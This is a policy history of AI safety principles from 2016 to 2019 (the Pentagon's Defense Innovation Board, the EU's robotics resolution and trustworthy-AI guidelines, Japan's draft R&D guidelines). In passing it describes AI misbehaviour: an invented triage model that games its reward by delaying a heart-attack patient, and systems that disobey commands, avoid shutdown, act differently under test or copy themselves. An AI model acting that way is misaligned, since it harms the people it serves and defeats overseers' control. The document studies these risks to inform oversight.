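Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary, approved a classified AI strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). On 12 February 2019, the Department of Defense published an unclassified summary of it with a section called "Leading in military ethics and AI safety".

The strategy has six lines of effort on ethics and safety:

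- develop ethical principles for AI in defence
- invest in research on resilient, robust, reliable and secure AI
- keep funding research on explaining AI's decisions
- promote transparency in AI research
- argue for worldwide guidelines on military AI
- use AI to reduce civilian casualties and other collateral damage

It also promises "pioneering approaches" to testing, verifying and validating AI. These are commitments to do research and write rules later, so they set no test that a programme manager could fail. The last item is about using AI to make war safer for civilians, which is a separate problem from making AI safe. A targeting system might reduce harm to civilians on average and still fail in ways that nobody understands.

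The department had asked the Defense Innovation Board for the ethical principles in July 2018. The board, an independent committee chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, advised the department but did not speak for it. It spent 15 months on the task, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tested the principles in a classified session against current intelligence about how AI might be used in war.

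### Five principles

The Defense Innovation Board issued its recommendations on 31 October 2019 (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). Its short *AI Principles* proposes that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A supporting document of more than 70 pages explains why.

"Responsible" means that people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for what AI systems do. The Defense Innovation Board applied this to the people who design, buy and test a system, the commanders who use it, and investigations after the fighting. "Equitable" means taking steps to avoid unintended bias that harms people. The board avoided the word "fair" because the armed forces want an unfair advantage over their enemies. "Traceable" means that technical experts understand how a system works and can audit its data, methods and design.

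The other two principles contain most of the safety content. A reliable system has "an explicit, well-defined domain of use", and the department tests its safety, security and robustness within that domain for as long as the system exists. The domain of use is much like a self-driving car's operational design domain. Testing has to continue because new data, new software and connections to other systems can change how an AI system behaves.

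The board admitted that nobody knew how to do all of this. It wrote that traditional testing was "insufficient" for systems that keep learning in use, partly because the domain can be extremely hard to define. Engineers would need to verify such a system while it was running. The board also wrote that adequate testing of several AI systems working together "may in fact be impossible" because there are too many possible situations.

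The board cited the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had completed over 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident, as evidence that the armed forces could manage dangerous technology. By the formula used for self-driving cars, this record gives 95% confidence that accidents happen less than once in about 2,300 reactor-years. But this impressive record applies to reactors whose designs change slowly, while a learning system might work very differently after its next update.

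"Governable" concerns problems that testing has missed. A governable system should fulfil its intended function while being able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". It should also allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior". A system can disengage by handing its task to a person, without shutting down completely. Harm includes damage to the department's own communications and its ability to make decisions.

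The supporting document is more specific than the principle. It recommends that designers list the ways a system might fail, isolate its parts so that one failure doesn't spread, and, where appropriate, make it safe to interrupt. For risky tasks, AI systems "need to know when they do not know something". They should detect when they have left their intended domain, then ask a human operator for guidance or stop. "Concrete Problems" had set much the same goal.

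### Why the board wrote "escalatory"

The worst accident the Defense Innovation Board described was a "flash war" that nobody had chosen to start. If two countries' AI systems respond to each other in seconds, a mistake by one can provoke the other before any official understands what is happening. The board took the term from flash crashes, in which automated trading sends prices plunging. Leaders normally get out of a crisis by political or diplomatic means, which may be too slow to stop a flash war.

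The board wrote "human or automated" because a person is a poor safeguard against a process that ends before she can act. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices hit a set threshold, and the board suggested military equivalents, such as limiting how much force a system can use, separating AI systems used in cyber operations from one another, or requiring several authorisations for some operations.

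The board also recognised that competition can cause accidents, warning that time pressure could lead to the use of "poorly understood systems". This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called structural risk earlier that year. But the same document says that the United States must keep its technological advantage. The shorter document quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, on his fear of facing an enemy with "a fully AI-enabled force" when his own side has none, a fear that gives officials who share it a reason to shorten testing.

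The board responded by asking the department, in its fifth recommendation, to study escalation, deterrence, the spread of dangerous systems, and commitments between nations that would benefit all sides. It did not recommend that the department slow down, or that the department offer to slow down if others did.

### What the department changed

The department adopted the five principles in February 2020. The official announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, says the department was following the board's recommendations, but officials had edited them. The table compares the board's wording with the adopted text, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*.

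| Subject | The board, October 2019 | The department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of a reliable system | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "explicit, well-defined uses" |
| Qualities to test | "safety, security, and robustness" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| What a governable system avoids | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Switching off | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
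| When to switch off | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |
| Verb | "should" | "will" |

"Will" is firmer than "should", and "consequences" covers more than "harm or disruption", but the other changes mostly weaken the text. A use is what a system is for, such as finding trucks in aerial photographs. A domain also includes the conditions, such as desert terrain in daylight. Accidents often happen when the conditions change but the use stays the same. Similarly, a system that is effective on a clear day may not be robust enough for fog. A careful tester could still read "well-defined uses" as including the conditions, but the wording does not require it.

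The adopted text no longer mentions automatic shutdown, though it does not rule it out. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported Jack Shanahan's explanation that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a system that shows unintended behaviour. It is unclear from this explanation whether deactivation must be fast enough to stop a flash war.

### A classifier in the snow

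The board pointed out that AI makes mistakes no person would make, and gave the example of an image classifier that confused a turtle with a rifle. A more ordinary failure better shows what the two principles require. Suppose a drone carries a classifier that marks military vehicles in its pictures so that human analysts can look at those pictures first. Its developers trained and tested it on daytime pictures of deserts, and the drone is then sent to a snowy region. The numbers below are invented.

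Out of every 1,000 vehicles in the desert, 50 are military. The classifier correctly marks 98% of those as military, which is 49, and wrongly marks 1% of the 950 civilian ones, which is about 10. So roughly 84% of the vehicles it marks are military. In the snow, with the same mix of vehicles, it correctly marks 90% of the military ones and wrongly marks 10% of the civilian ones. That is 45 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones, so 32% of the vehicles it marks are military, even though its accuracy over all vehicles has fallen only from 99% to 90%.

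| Stage | Reliable | Governable |
|---|---|---|
| Design | State the domain, including terrain, light, weather and altitude | Decide how the system will recognise unfamiliar pictures and who will take over |
| Testing | Measure both kinds of error inside the domain and near its edges | Show it snow, check that it raises an alarm, and practise the handover |
| Use | Keep the drone inside the domain and test again after each update | Stop marking vehicles in the snow and send the pictures to analysts unmarked |
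| Afterwards | Collect pictures of snow, retrain, and test before extending the domain | Find out why an alarm came late or not at all |

If everyone follows the "reliable" column, the drone never flies over snow with its classifier on. The "governable" column matters when somebody has ignored the limits or the weather has changed. The hard part is detecting when this has happened. The classifier's own confidence is an unreliable guide, since learning systems are often confident when they are wrong. Engineers could add a second program that compares each picture with the training pictures, or a rule that switches the classifier off outside certain map coordinates. The rule is cruder but easier to test.

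Neither would catch every change. Suppose the drone stays in the desert and the classifier works exactly as it did in testing, but most of the army has left, so only 5 in every 1,000 vehicles are military. The classifier finds nearly all of those 5 but also wrongly marks about 10 civilian vehicles, so only about 33% of its marks are right, almost as bad as in the snow. Every picture still looks familiar and the drone is where it should be, so both would miss the change. An analyst who kept count might notice that the classifier was marking far fewer vehicles than before.

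Switching off this classifier does little harm, because analysts can look at the pictures themselves. Switching off a ship's missile defences during an attack would do much more harm. The supporting document mentions neither case, but it says that careful treatment of a failing system depends on the task and the risks. The same principle may therefore require a quick shutdown in one system and a slow, partial one in another.

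### Safety research and machines that disobey

The board drew on safety research more directly than the White House had. Amodei and Felten took part in its expert sessions, and its staff interviewed Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the task force behind the 2016 research plan. The board noted that these people did not necessarily endorse the result. It recommended a university research programme and an annual conference on AI safety, security and robustness.

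On safe interruption, the Defense Innovation Board cited the DeepMind and Oxford work that British MPs had called a "kill switch", and a 2017 paper that extends it to many systems learning together. It acknowledged that interrupting a learning system without spoiling what it learns is "no easy task". The Board was less careful about distributional shift. A footnote cites "Concrete Problems" but describes the problem as a system continuing to learn in use and picking up unwanted behaviour. The classifier in the snow failed even though it had stopped learning before deployment. A reader of the footnote might wrongly conclude that freezing a system's software solves the problem. The Board gave wrong objectives only half a sentence, in a list of things that might go wrong with predictive systems.

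The supporting document does not discuss superintelligence or human-level general AI, even to set them aside. It calls the speed and direction of AI progress "highly uncertain", whereas the White House had been confident that general AI was decades away.

One footnote comes closer to discussing loss of control than anything in the White House policy report's "Safety and Control" section. The board discussed whether the department should build only AI systems that people can disable completely. It noted that the armed forces already used non-AI weapons that nobody could turn off or recall after a certain point, so a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". But it also wrote that concerns about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable". It said these reasons led it to frame the principle as it did.

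The drafters had sharper wording in front of them and clearly translated it into milder terms. Machines that disobey became "unintended escalatory or other behavior", and complete disablement became "disengagement or deactivation". The board had a practical reason for the second change, since a missile in flight is hard to switch off whether or not it contains AI. But unlike a missile, which stops when it lands, a computer program that nobody can recall may keep running and copy itself.

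### Objections and replies

Critics have mostly objected that the principles are too vague to follow. Michael McQuade, a member of the board, told a public meeting that people who would use these systems needed "clarity", as Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) reported. Yet the first principle asks for "appropriate" judgment without saying how much that is. The board replied by quoting American diplomats, who had defended the same word in 2016 by arguing that no single standard could fit every weapon. The right amount of judgment depends on what the weapon does, how near civilians are and how quickly the situation may change. That is a good reason to leave numbers out of a general principle, but somebody then has to specify them elsewhere.

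Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted that the board's recommendations were not binding, though it expected the department to carry out many of them. CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation* judged the principles good overall but predicted they would be hard to apply.

A more serious problem is that the principles include no test for compliance. They don't set an acceptable error rate, or specify who decides it or what happens to a system that falls short. The board recommended reliability benchmarks, a classification of AI uses by risk, and checks by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that the department was applying the principles. But the center's main job was to speed up the adoption of AI, so it would have been checking projects it also wanted to succeed. Uber's self-driving group had a similar conflict before the crash in Tempe.

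The board had asked MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, to review how the department tested AI. MITRE found that many projects had little or no support for testing and that the department had no adequate tools for validating machine learning models. It added that the department's testers would not understand a model as well as the people who had built it. It recommended more money for early research on testing, which hardly any part of the defence secretary's office was then funding. Without better tools, any promise to test a system throughout its life depended partly on tests that had yet to be invented.

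Finally, a switch is useful only if someone notices the fault in time, as the supervisor in Tempe did not. The board partly anticipated this problem by asking for systems that monitor themselves and can shut down automatically. But self-monitoring software can also be wrong, and it is least likely to work in situations its designers did not imagine. The board mentioned in another context that armed forces may want AI that surprises the enemy, so unexpected behaviour is sometimes intended. A monitor that stopped all unusual behaviour would make such a system useless, but a more permissive one might fail to stop an action that starts a war by accident.

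### Reissue and implementation

In May 2021 the deputy defence secretary reaffirmed the five principles in a memorandum. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* credited them with changing how the department thought about responsible AI but called them "not quite sufficient" as a guide to developing, buying and using it. In June 2022 the department published a strategy and "implementation pathway" that assigned specific tasks. CSIS had warned two and a half years earlier that this would be the difficult part.

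The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dated 25 January, replaced the 2012 directive of the same number. It kept the aim of minimising failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and created a working group on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, published a commentary on this first major update in more than ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the new text revised the old policy without radically changing it, and called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

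## Technical robustness and safety in the EU guidelines, 2017 to 2019

Unlike the US Department of Defense, which wrote its AI principles for its own staff, politicians and experts in the European Union wrote for everyone who makes or uses AI. They began with the question of who should pay when a robot hurts someone. The European Parliament adopted a resolution on robots and civil law in February 2017. In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published guidelines that made "technical robustness and safety" one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Early drafts of both texts had stronger language about losing control of AI than the final versions.

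### The Parliament's resolution on robots

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) opens with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. In the background to their requests, the members of the Parliament included the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", but they didn't explain what might follow or why it should concern a legislature.

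Mady Delvaux, the MEP who steered the text through the Parliament, thought that AI might surpass people within a few decades. The first draft, Delvaux (2016), *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, warned that if people did not prepare, this could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation, and perhaps its survival. By February 2017 the MEPs had removed the date and the warning but kept the forecast that AI might surpass people. The White House had argued for setting the danger aside, but the MEPs gave no reason for removing the warning.

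The MEPs asked that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times" and that governments stimulate research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of AI. But in the same paragraph they also asked for more support for the EU's robotics research programme and a smoother path from the laboratory to the market. They wanted the law to cover only developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, so it would have to deal with machines that surpass people only if those arrived by about 2032.

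Most of the resolution is about liability. Under a 1985 European directive, the victim of a faulty product has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Suppose a care robot has no defect when it leaves the factory, but learns to move faster while working in an old man's flat and knocks him over. The owner did nothing wrong, and the maker can argue that the robot was not defective when sold. The MEPs thought existing law would not cover such cases because a robot that learns is to some degree unpredictable.

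The MEPs asked the Commission to consider two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, the injured person would have to prove only that the robot's harmful functioning caused the injury. Under a risk management approach, the person best able to reduce the risk would be liable, even without negligence. Under either approach, compulsory insurance could compensate the victim, and a fund could cover uninsured robots. The MEPs wrote that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being, and they thought that the longer someone had trained a robot, the more responsibility the trainer should bear. Legal status as "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots attracted the most attention, but it was only one of several options that the MEPs wanted the Commission to study.

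Liability can prevent accidents as well as compensate victims, because insurers charge more to cover a dangerous robot, which gives its maker a reason to make it safer. This works when accidents are common enough for insurers to estimate their cost and small enough for somebody to pay for the damage. A disaster caused by a machine that nobody could stop might be too rare to estimate and too large for anyone to pay for.

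The MEPs also wanted a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and technical staff. The agency would monitor how people used robots and recommend rules. Advanced robots would carry a "black box" that recorded their actions and the logic behind them, and investigators could examine a robot's source code after an accident. Investigators of the Tempe crash used similar records a year later.

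A voluntary charter in the annex includes a safety principle that the American and British reports lacked. The charter calls reversibility "a necessary condition of controllability", meaning that a robot should be able to identify which of its actions it can undo, and how. A cleaning robot can put a box back where it was but cannot restore a broken vase, so it could ask before doing anything irreversible. Its designers then wouldn't have to list every valuable object. The principle would be much harder to apply to a system that gives advice or publishes text, because nobody can make people forget what they have read.

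The charter's advice on switching robots off is weaker. Designers should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" if these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. The charter doesn't mention that a learning robot might come to avoid the switch, although the DeepMind and Oxford work on that problem had come out eight months earlier. The MEPs gave a better answer about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics than the British witnesses had given Jim Dowd. They regarded the laws as addressed to designers, makers and operators, since nobody can convert them into machine code.

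The MEPs passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. EUbusiness explained that the Commission could refuse the request but had to give reasons.

### The expert group and its guidelines

The Commission's AI strategy of April 2018 called for more investment, preparation for economic change, and an "appropriate ethical and legal framework". To help with the framework, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI that June. Wired-Gov's *European Commission takes forward expert group's AI guidelines* describes the members as 52 independent experts from academia, industry and civil society. *No red lines*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus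 and IBM, not including those from lobbying associations.

The group had to write ethics guidelines first and then recommendations on policy and investment. It published a draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018. The European Commission's consultation page, *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), records more than 500 comments by the closing date of 1 February 2019. The group had about two months to read them and revise the text before the final version came out on 8 April.

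The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gives the same commercial reason for safety as the organisers of the Pittsburgh workshop: people may not use AI they don't trust. It also states the accident framing briefly, saying that even when intentions are good, "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm".

The draft gave trustworthy AI two components, an ethical purpose and technical robustness. The final version has three. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists them as lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness covers a system's social environment as well as its engineering. The group also reduced ten requirements to seven:

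1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

In the draft, robustness and safety were separate requirements. Robustness meant coping with errors, attacks and inconsistencies. Safety meant that a system "will indeed do what it is supposed to do", without harming its users, resources or the environment. The final version combines the two and puts most of the draft's safety text under a subheading about fallback plans. Combining them is tidy because an unreliable system is usually unsafe, but it makes it harder to see that a robust system can still have the wrong objective.

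### What the second requirement covers

Under the final guidelines, developers should make systems that "reliably behave as intended" while minimising unintentional and unexpected harm and preventing unacceptable harm. The guidelines don't specify whose intention counts. A hospital's managers may intend a system to save money while its doctors intend it to save lives, and the system's developers can test only the written goal. The guidelines also don't define the "unacceptable" harm that developers must prevent rather than just minimise.

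Under this general aim are four parts, which PANELFIT, a project on data protection and research ethics, also uses to organise its own advice.

The first is resilience to attack and security. An attacker may corrupt a system's training data, steal or interfere with its model, or break into the computers that run it. In the draft, the group noted that hacking can make a system "purposefully follow a different course of action than its original purpose". In the final version, it also asked developers to consider whether somebody could misuse a system that works correctly, which extends the requirement from accidents to misuse. In both versions, the passage is mainly about hacking but also includes advice about unfamiliar conditions, which it calls "unexpected situations".

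The guidelines next cover fallback plans and general safety. If something goes wrong, a system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or wait for a human operator. For example, a loan system that receives an application unlike any in its training data could apply the bank's old rules or pass the application to a clerk. As with the Pentagon's "governable" systems, a fallback plan helps only if the system or a person detects the problem.

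The group added to the draft the idea that the amount of protection should depend on the risk, which depends on how capable the system is. If the system or *the process of developing it* may be especially dangerous, developers should prepare and test safety measures beforehand. Most official advice of these years concerned products about to enter use, but this sentence also applies to a system that could do harm while still in the laboratory. That makes it more relevant to long-term misalignment than anything else in the requirement. However, the group did not mention misalignment or suggest how developers could recognise a system that could do harm during development.

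Accuracy is a system's ability to make correct judgments. The draft's definition also included "an AI's confidence", which is different from accuracy. Under the final guidelines, a system should instead indicate how likely its errors are when it can't avoid them. If a weather program gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, people can plan around its errors.

The last part is reliability and reproducibility. A reliable system works properly with many kinds of input and in many situations, while a reproducible one behaves the same way when somebody repeats a test under the same conditions. A system that makes the same mistake every time is reproducible but not reliable. Without reproducibility, outsiders can't check a developer's claims.

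In the draft, the experts also wrote that traditional testing was "not enough" for AI and that developers should continue testing after deployment. They suggested having a diverse group of people test the system, attacking it deliberately, and paying outsiders who find faults. Andrew Critch had wanted this kind of deliberate search for failures when he wrote to the White House in 2016.

The group wrote in its draft that systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". This closely matches the problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls scalable oversight, which it illustrates with a cleaning robot whose owner can inspect the office only occasionally. The draft placed the requirement under the governance of autonomous systems and didn't explain it. The final passage on human oversight omits it but keeps a simpler rule, that the less oversight people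 can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

### The assessment list in a hospital

The third chapter of the guidelines ends with a long list of questions for developers and users. *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, an online guide that reproduces the section on fallback plans, includes the group's warning that completing the list is not evidence of legal compliance. The group also expected users to adapt the questions to each system.

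Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The model, trained on the hospital's records of past patients, uses each patient's age, pulse and symptoms to predict who is in danger of dying. The example and its numbers are invented.

The list includes questions about what definition of accuracy the use requires and what harm wrong predictions would do. These would be useful immediately. If 20 of every 1,000 patients are in danger, a model that classifies nobody as urgent is right 98% of the time but misses all 20. A model that finds 18 of the 20 but gives 100 false alarms is right about only 898 patients, or 89.8%, yet a sensible doctor would prefer it. A hospital that answered the questions honestly would count the missed patients separately.

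The table shows how the list would deal with some other failures.

| Failure | What the list asks | Would the hospital find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters the patient records | Whether the system is vulnerable to attacks on its data | Probably |
| The network fails on a busy night | Whether there is a fallback plan and whether anyone has tested it | Yes, if nurses have practised without the model |
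| A new virus brings unfamiliar symptoms | How the system behaves in unexpected situations | Only if the testers try something similar |
| Nurses stop questioning the model | Whether there are safeguards against relying on it too much | Yes, if somebody checks how nurses use it |
| The records teach the model the wrong lesson | Whether the system meets its goals | Only if somebody questions what the records measure |
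| The model raises its score by defeating its purpose | Nothing directly | Probably not |

The fifth failure could arise if the hospital had always rushed patients with both asthma and pneumonia into intensive care. Few of them would have died, so the model would learn to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia and put these patients at the back of the queue. Its predictions would look accurate when tested on past records. A doctor who examined how the model made its predictions might spot the mistake, so the transparency requirement could help more than the safety requirement.

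For the sixth, suppose the hospital replaces the model with one that keeps learning and earns reward for reducing the average wait. One doctor is on duty. A man with a heart attack needs an hour of her time, and ten people with sprained ankles need six minutes each. If she treats the man first, the average wait is about 79 minutes. If she treats him last, the average falls to 30 minutes because the other ten wait less, so the model would learn to leave him until last.

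The hospital could complete the list without discovering this. The list includes a question about whether someone monitors the system against its goals, and the system has done very well by the goal the managers chose. A thoughtful manager would catch the problem under the questions about possible harm to patients, but nothing on the list suggests that a system might search for such a shortcut. There is also no question about whether a system could behave differently during a test. The list covers the need for a stop button, but not whether the system might have a reason to keep anyone from pressing it. Those questions would have been pointless for a triage model in 2019, but the group wrote its guidelines for AI in general.

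The list is also a self-assessment with no pass mark, like the letters that the American road safety agency asked carmakers to submit. A hospital can answer "yes" to every question without showing anyone its evidence. The group warned against treating the list as a box-ticking exercise. The Commission ran a trial in which organisations used the list and sent in comments until 1 December 2019, and the group published a revised list in July 2020.

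### From red lines to concerns

The group's hardest argument was over which uses of AI should be ruled out for everyone. The text had at least three versions, which critics have sometimes confused.

*EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a comment on the December draft by the law firm Freshfields, describes an earlier version that had leaked. The leaked version had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", which listed uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the published draft, the corresponding section is called "Critical concerns raised by AI". Public comments can't explain the new heading, because it was changed before the public consultation began.

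Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) found that the final text kept many of the draft's core elements. That is fair of the text as a whole, but the section on concerns changed more than most.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the section | In the first chapter, on ethical purpose | After the assessment list, alongside examples of AI's opportunities |
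| Governments that score citizens | "Never" in the passage on citizens' rights, though the section on concerns is milder | Scoring needs a clear justification and must be proportionate and fair |
| AI that passes for a person | People must always know, or be able to find out | Kept |
| Autonomous weapons | Support for the European Parliament's call for a common legal position | Kept |
| Longer-term concerns | Three examples, with explanations | A shorter paragraph, with the examples in a footnote |
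| Disagreement in the group | Two notes to readers that members had not agreed | Removed |

The row on scoring has the clearest example of a prohibition dropped between the December draft and the final April version. The draft said that "citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Under the final wording, a government could argue that its scoring is allowed, since most governments think their measures are justified and proportionate.

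In the December draft, the experts said longer-term concerns were "highly controversial" among themselves and asked the public for help. They gave three examples that still seemed very distant: AI with conscious experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgments, and general AI that improves itself without supervision. They thought such developments were perhaps very unlikely but potentially very harmful, and that Europe should therefore spend something on reducing the uncertainty. The White House report had not weighed low probability against potential harm.

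A footnote explained the danger of the third example, self-improving general AI. Such a system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same through each round of improvement. The long-term paragraph in the American research plan also tied the danger to machines that redesign themselves.

The final version, published in April, still has a paragraph on longer-term concerns that recommends assessing them regularly, so AlgorithmWatch exaggerated when it reported that the long-term section had disappeared completely. The paragraph's footnote mentions general AI and superintelligence but adds that many people consider them unrealistic. The final version dropped the advice to invest in finding out more about how a system might lose alignment. It also dropped the explanation of how that could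 happen, so readers can't learn from it why some people worry about general AI.

### Metzinger's account

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented the European University Association in the group and had helped to draw up the red lines. He criticised the guidelines before they were public, in a talk at the European Parliament on 19 March 2019. In his slides, *AI at the service of society* (Metzinger, 2019), he listed red lines among the things the guidelines should contain. He then said that no non-negotiable ones were left. He called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and complained that their concrete recommendations had no real normative substance.

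According to AlgorithmWatch, many of the group's industry representatives had pushed to delete the phrase "red lines" from the whole document. The final version refers to concerns and tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger objected that some things, especially fundamental rights, aren't negotiable. His op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published when the guidelines came out, lists AI that people can no longer understand and control among the uses he had wanted to rule out.

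It would have been remarkable for an official European group to prohibit that, because the prohibition comes close to a ban on long-term misalignment. It would also have been hard to apply. In 2019 nobody could fully explain why a large neural network gave a particular answer, so a literal reading might have banned ordinary photo software. A workable rule would have had to define how much understanding was enough and how much harm the system could do. The experts could have had sincere doubts about the red lines as well as commercial objections.

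The group's other defence is that it had no power to ban anything. The guidelines were voluntary, and the group had reserved its advice on regulation for its second document. A company might sign a list of prohibitions for the publicity and then ignore it. The final text also states that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and that some situations allow no acceptable trade-off. But it doesn't name any use of AI that this rules out, and developers are unlikely to decide on their own that their product violates human dignity.

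Metzinger's account of the pressure is plausible, but the public evidence for it comes mostly from him and people who agreed with him. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared his disappointment. He is a Swedish mathematician who was not a member of the group but had worked with Metzinger on passages it did not use. Within the group, Access Now, which campaigns for digital rights, had also criticised the industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, as its analyst Daniel Leufer says in *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. Access Now also takes money from technology companies, and Leufer said it was not an "anti-tech lobby".

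Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who belonged to the group and led the technology industry association DigitalEurope, declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch. The Commission refused a request for the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the members declared any conflicts of interest.

In the extracts from his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise of which he is "not proud" but also the best text in the world on the subject. He thought the United States and China had nothing comparable. He had a more basic objection to the title, calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (2019), which AlgorithmWatch wrote with Swiss researchers in response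 to the draft guidelines, had also rejected the term.

The word "trustworthy" has some practical importance for safety, even though people who call a ladder trustworthy mean only that it won't collapse. People check a ladder less once they trust it, and the supervisor in Tempe had treated her car the same way. The experts' questions about relying too much on AI suggest that they saw this danger, but they kept the term, and governments outside the EU were soon using it too.

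Some critics concluded that better guidelines would not be enough. Molavi (2019) called for effective red lines and wanted the next step to focus on enforcing the law. She also warned of "ethics shopping", in which companies choose the principles that suit them. Metzinger himself later defended the group's work against the Commission. After the Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether the ethicists in the group had only been a fig leaf. The English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, complains that the Commission did not listen to its own experts. A few prohibitions later returned as law in the EU's AI Act, including one on certain kinds of social scoring.

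## How "trustworthy AI" became the general term in 2019

The European experts chose a word, "trustworthy", that was already in use. The American research plan of October 2016 called for AI systems that were "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy", and a Japanese draft of 2017 used the word for machines that might supervise other machines. Both used it as an ordinary adjective, but by the summer of 2019 "trustworthy AI" had become the name of the whole subject. The EU guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April, and the OECD set out five principles for it in May. In June the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, and the US government gave its safety research a new heading that referred to "robust and trustworthy" systems.

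### Japan's draft guidelines of 2017

Japan had started work on international AI principles before "Concrete Problems" came out. In April 2016 it hosted a meeting of the G7's information ministers. *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, included a safety principle that AI should not endanger the lives or bodies of users or other people. The ministry suggested that the discussions refer to the OECD's existing guidelines on subjects such as privacy and security, and the ministers agreed to continue the discussions with the OECD's help.

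The ministry then set up an advisory group of professors and executives, including people from NEC, Fujitsu, Google and the Japanese branches of IBM and Microsoft. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (2017) came out on 28 July, eight days after China's national plan. The draft has nine principles, and its statement of purpose names "loss of control" as a risk.

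Under the third principle, controllability, developers should verify and validate a system before people use it. A footnote citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes two risks to look for. One is reward hacking, in which systems "formally achieve the goals assigned" without doing what their developers meant. The other is that a system that keeps learning in use may start to work in ways nobody intended.

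This footnote explains reward hacking better than the White House did when it wrote about common sense, because it attributes the fault to the difference between the assigned goal and the intended one. Another footnote, on verification and validation, helps show how developers might find the fault. A cleaning robot that closes its eyes has formally achieved the goal of seeing no mess, so it could pass verification but should fail validation.

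The Japanese drafters also wanted developers to pay attention to whether somebody could monitor a misbehaving system, shut it down, cut it off from networks or repair it. Either humans or "other trustworthy AI systems" could do this supervising. An AI supervisor can monitor a system faster than any person can, but somebody has to establish that the supervisor is trustworthy. If developers trained both systems on the same faulty data, the supervisor might make the same mistakes.

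The safety principle in the Japanese draft covers only harm to life, body or property that a system causes "through actuators or other devices". Actuators are the parts a machine uses to move things. The principle covers a robot arm that hits a worker, but probably not a program that gives a doctor bad advice. The draft therefore puts most of what researchers called AI safety under controllability, and robustness under security.

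The guidelines applied mainly to narrow AI, though the drafters expected their definition to cover general AI too. They exempted development in closed spaces such as laboratories and secure sandboxes, partly out of respect for academic freedom. The exemption is reasonable if any danger stays inside the laboratory, and the controllability principle recommends testing systems in such spaces. But it leaves nobody responsible under the guidelines for a system that escapes from a laboratory. The EU experts later asked for precautions where the development process might be especially dangerous.

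The draft guidelines were a proposal for other governments to discuss. They asked developers only to "pay attention to" controllability, and said it was "NOT appropriate" to treat the guidelines as a step towards regulation.

### From the Japanese draft to the OECD

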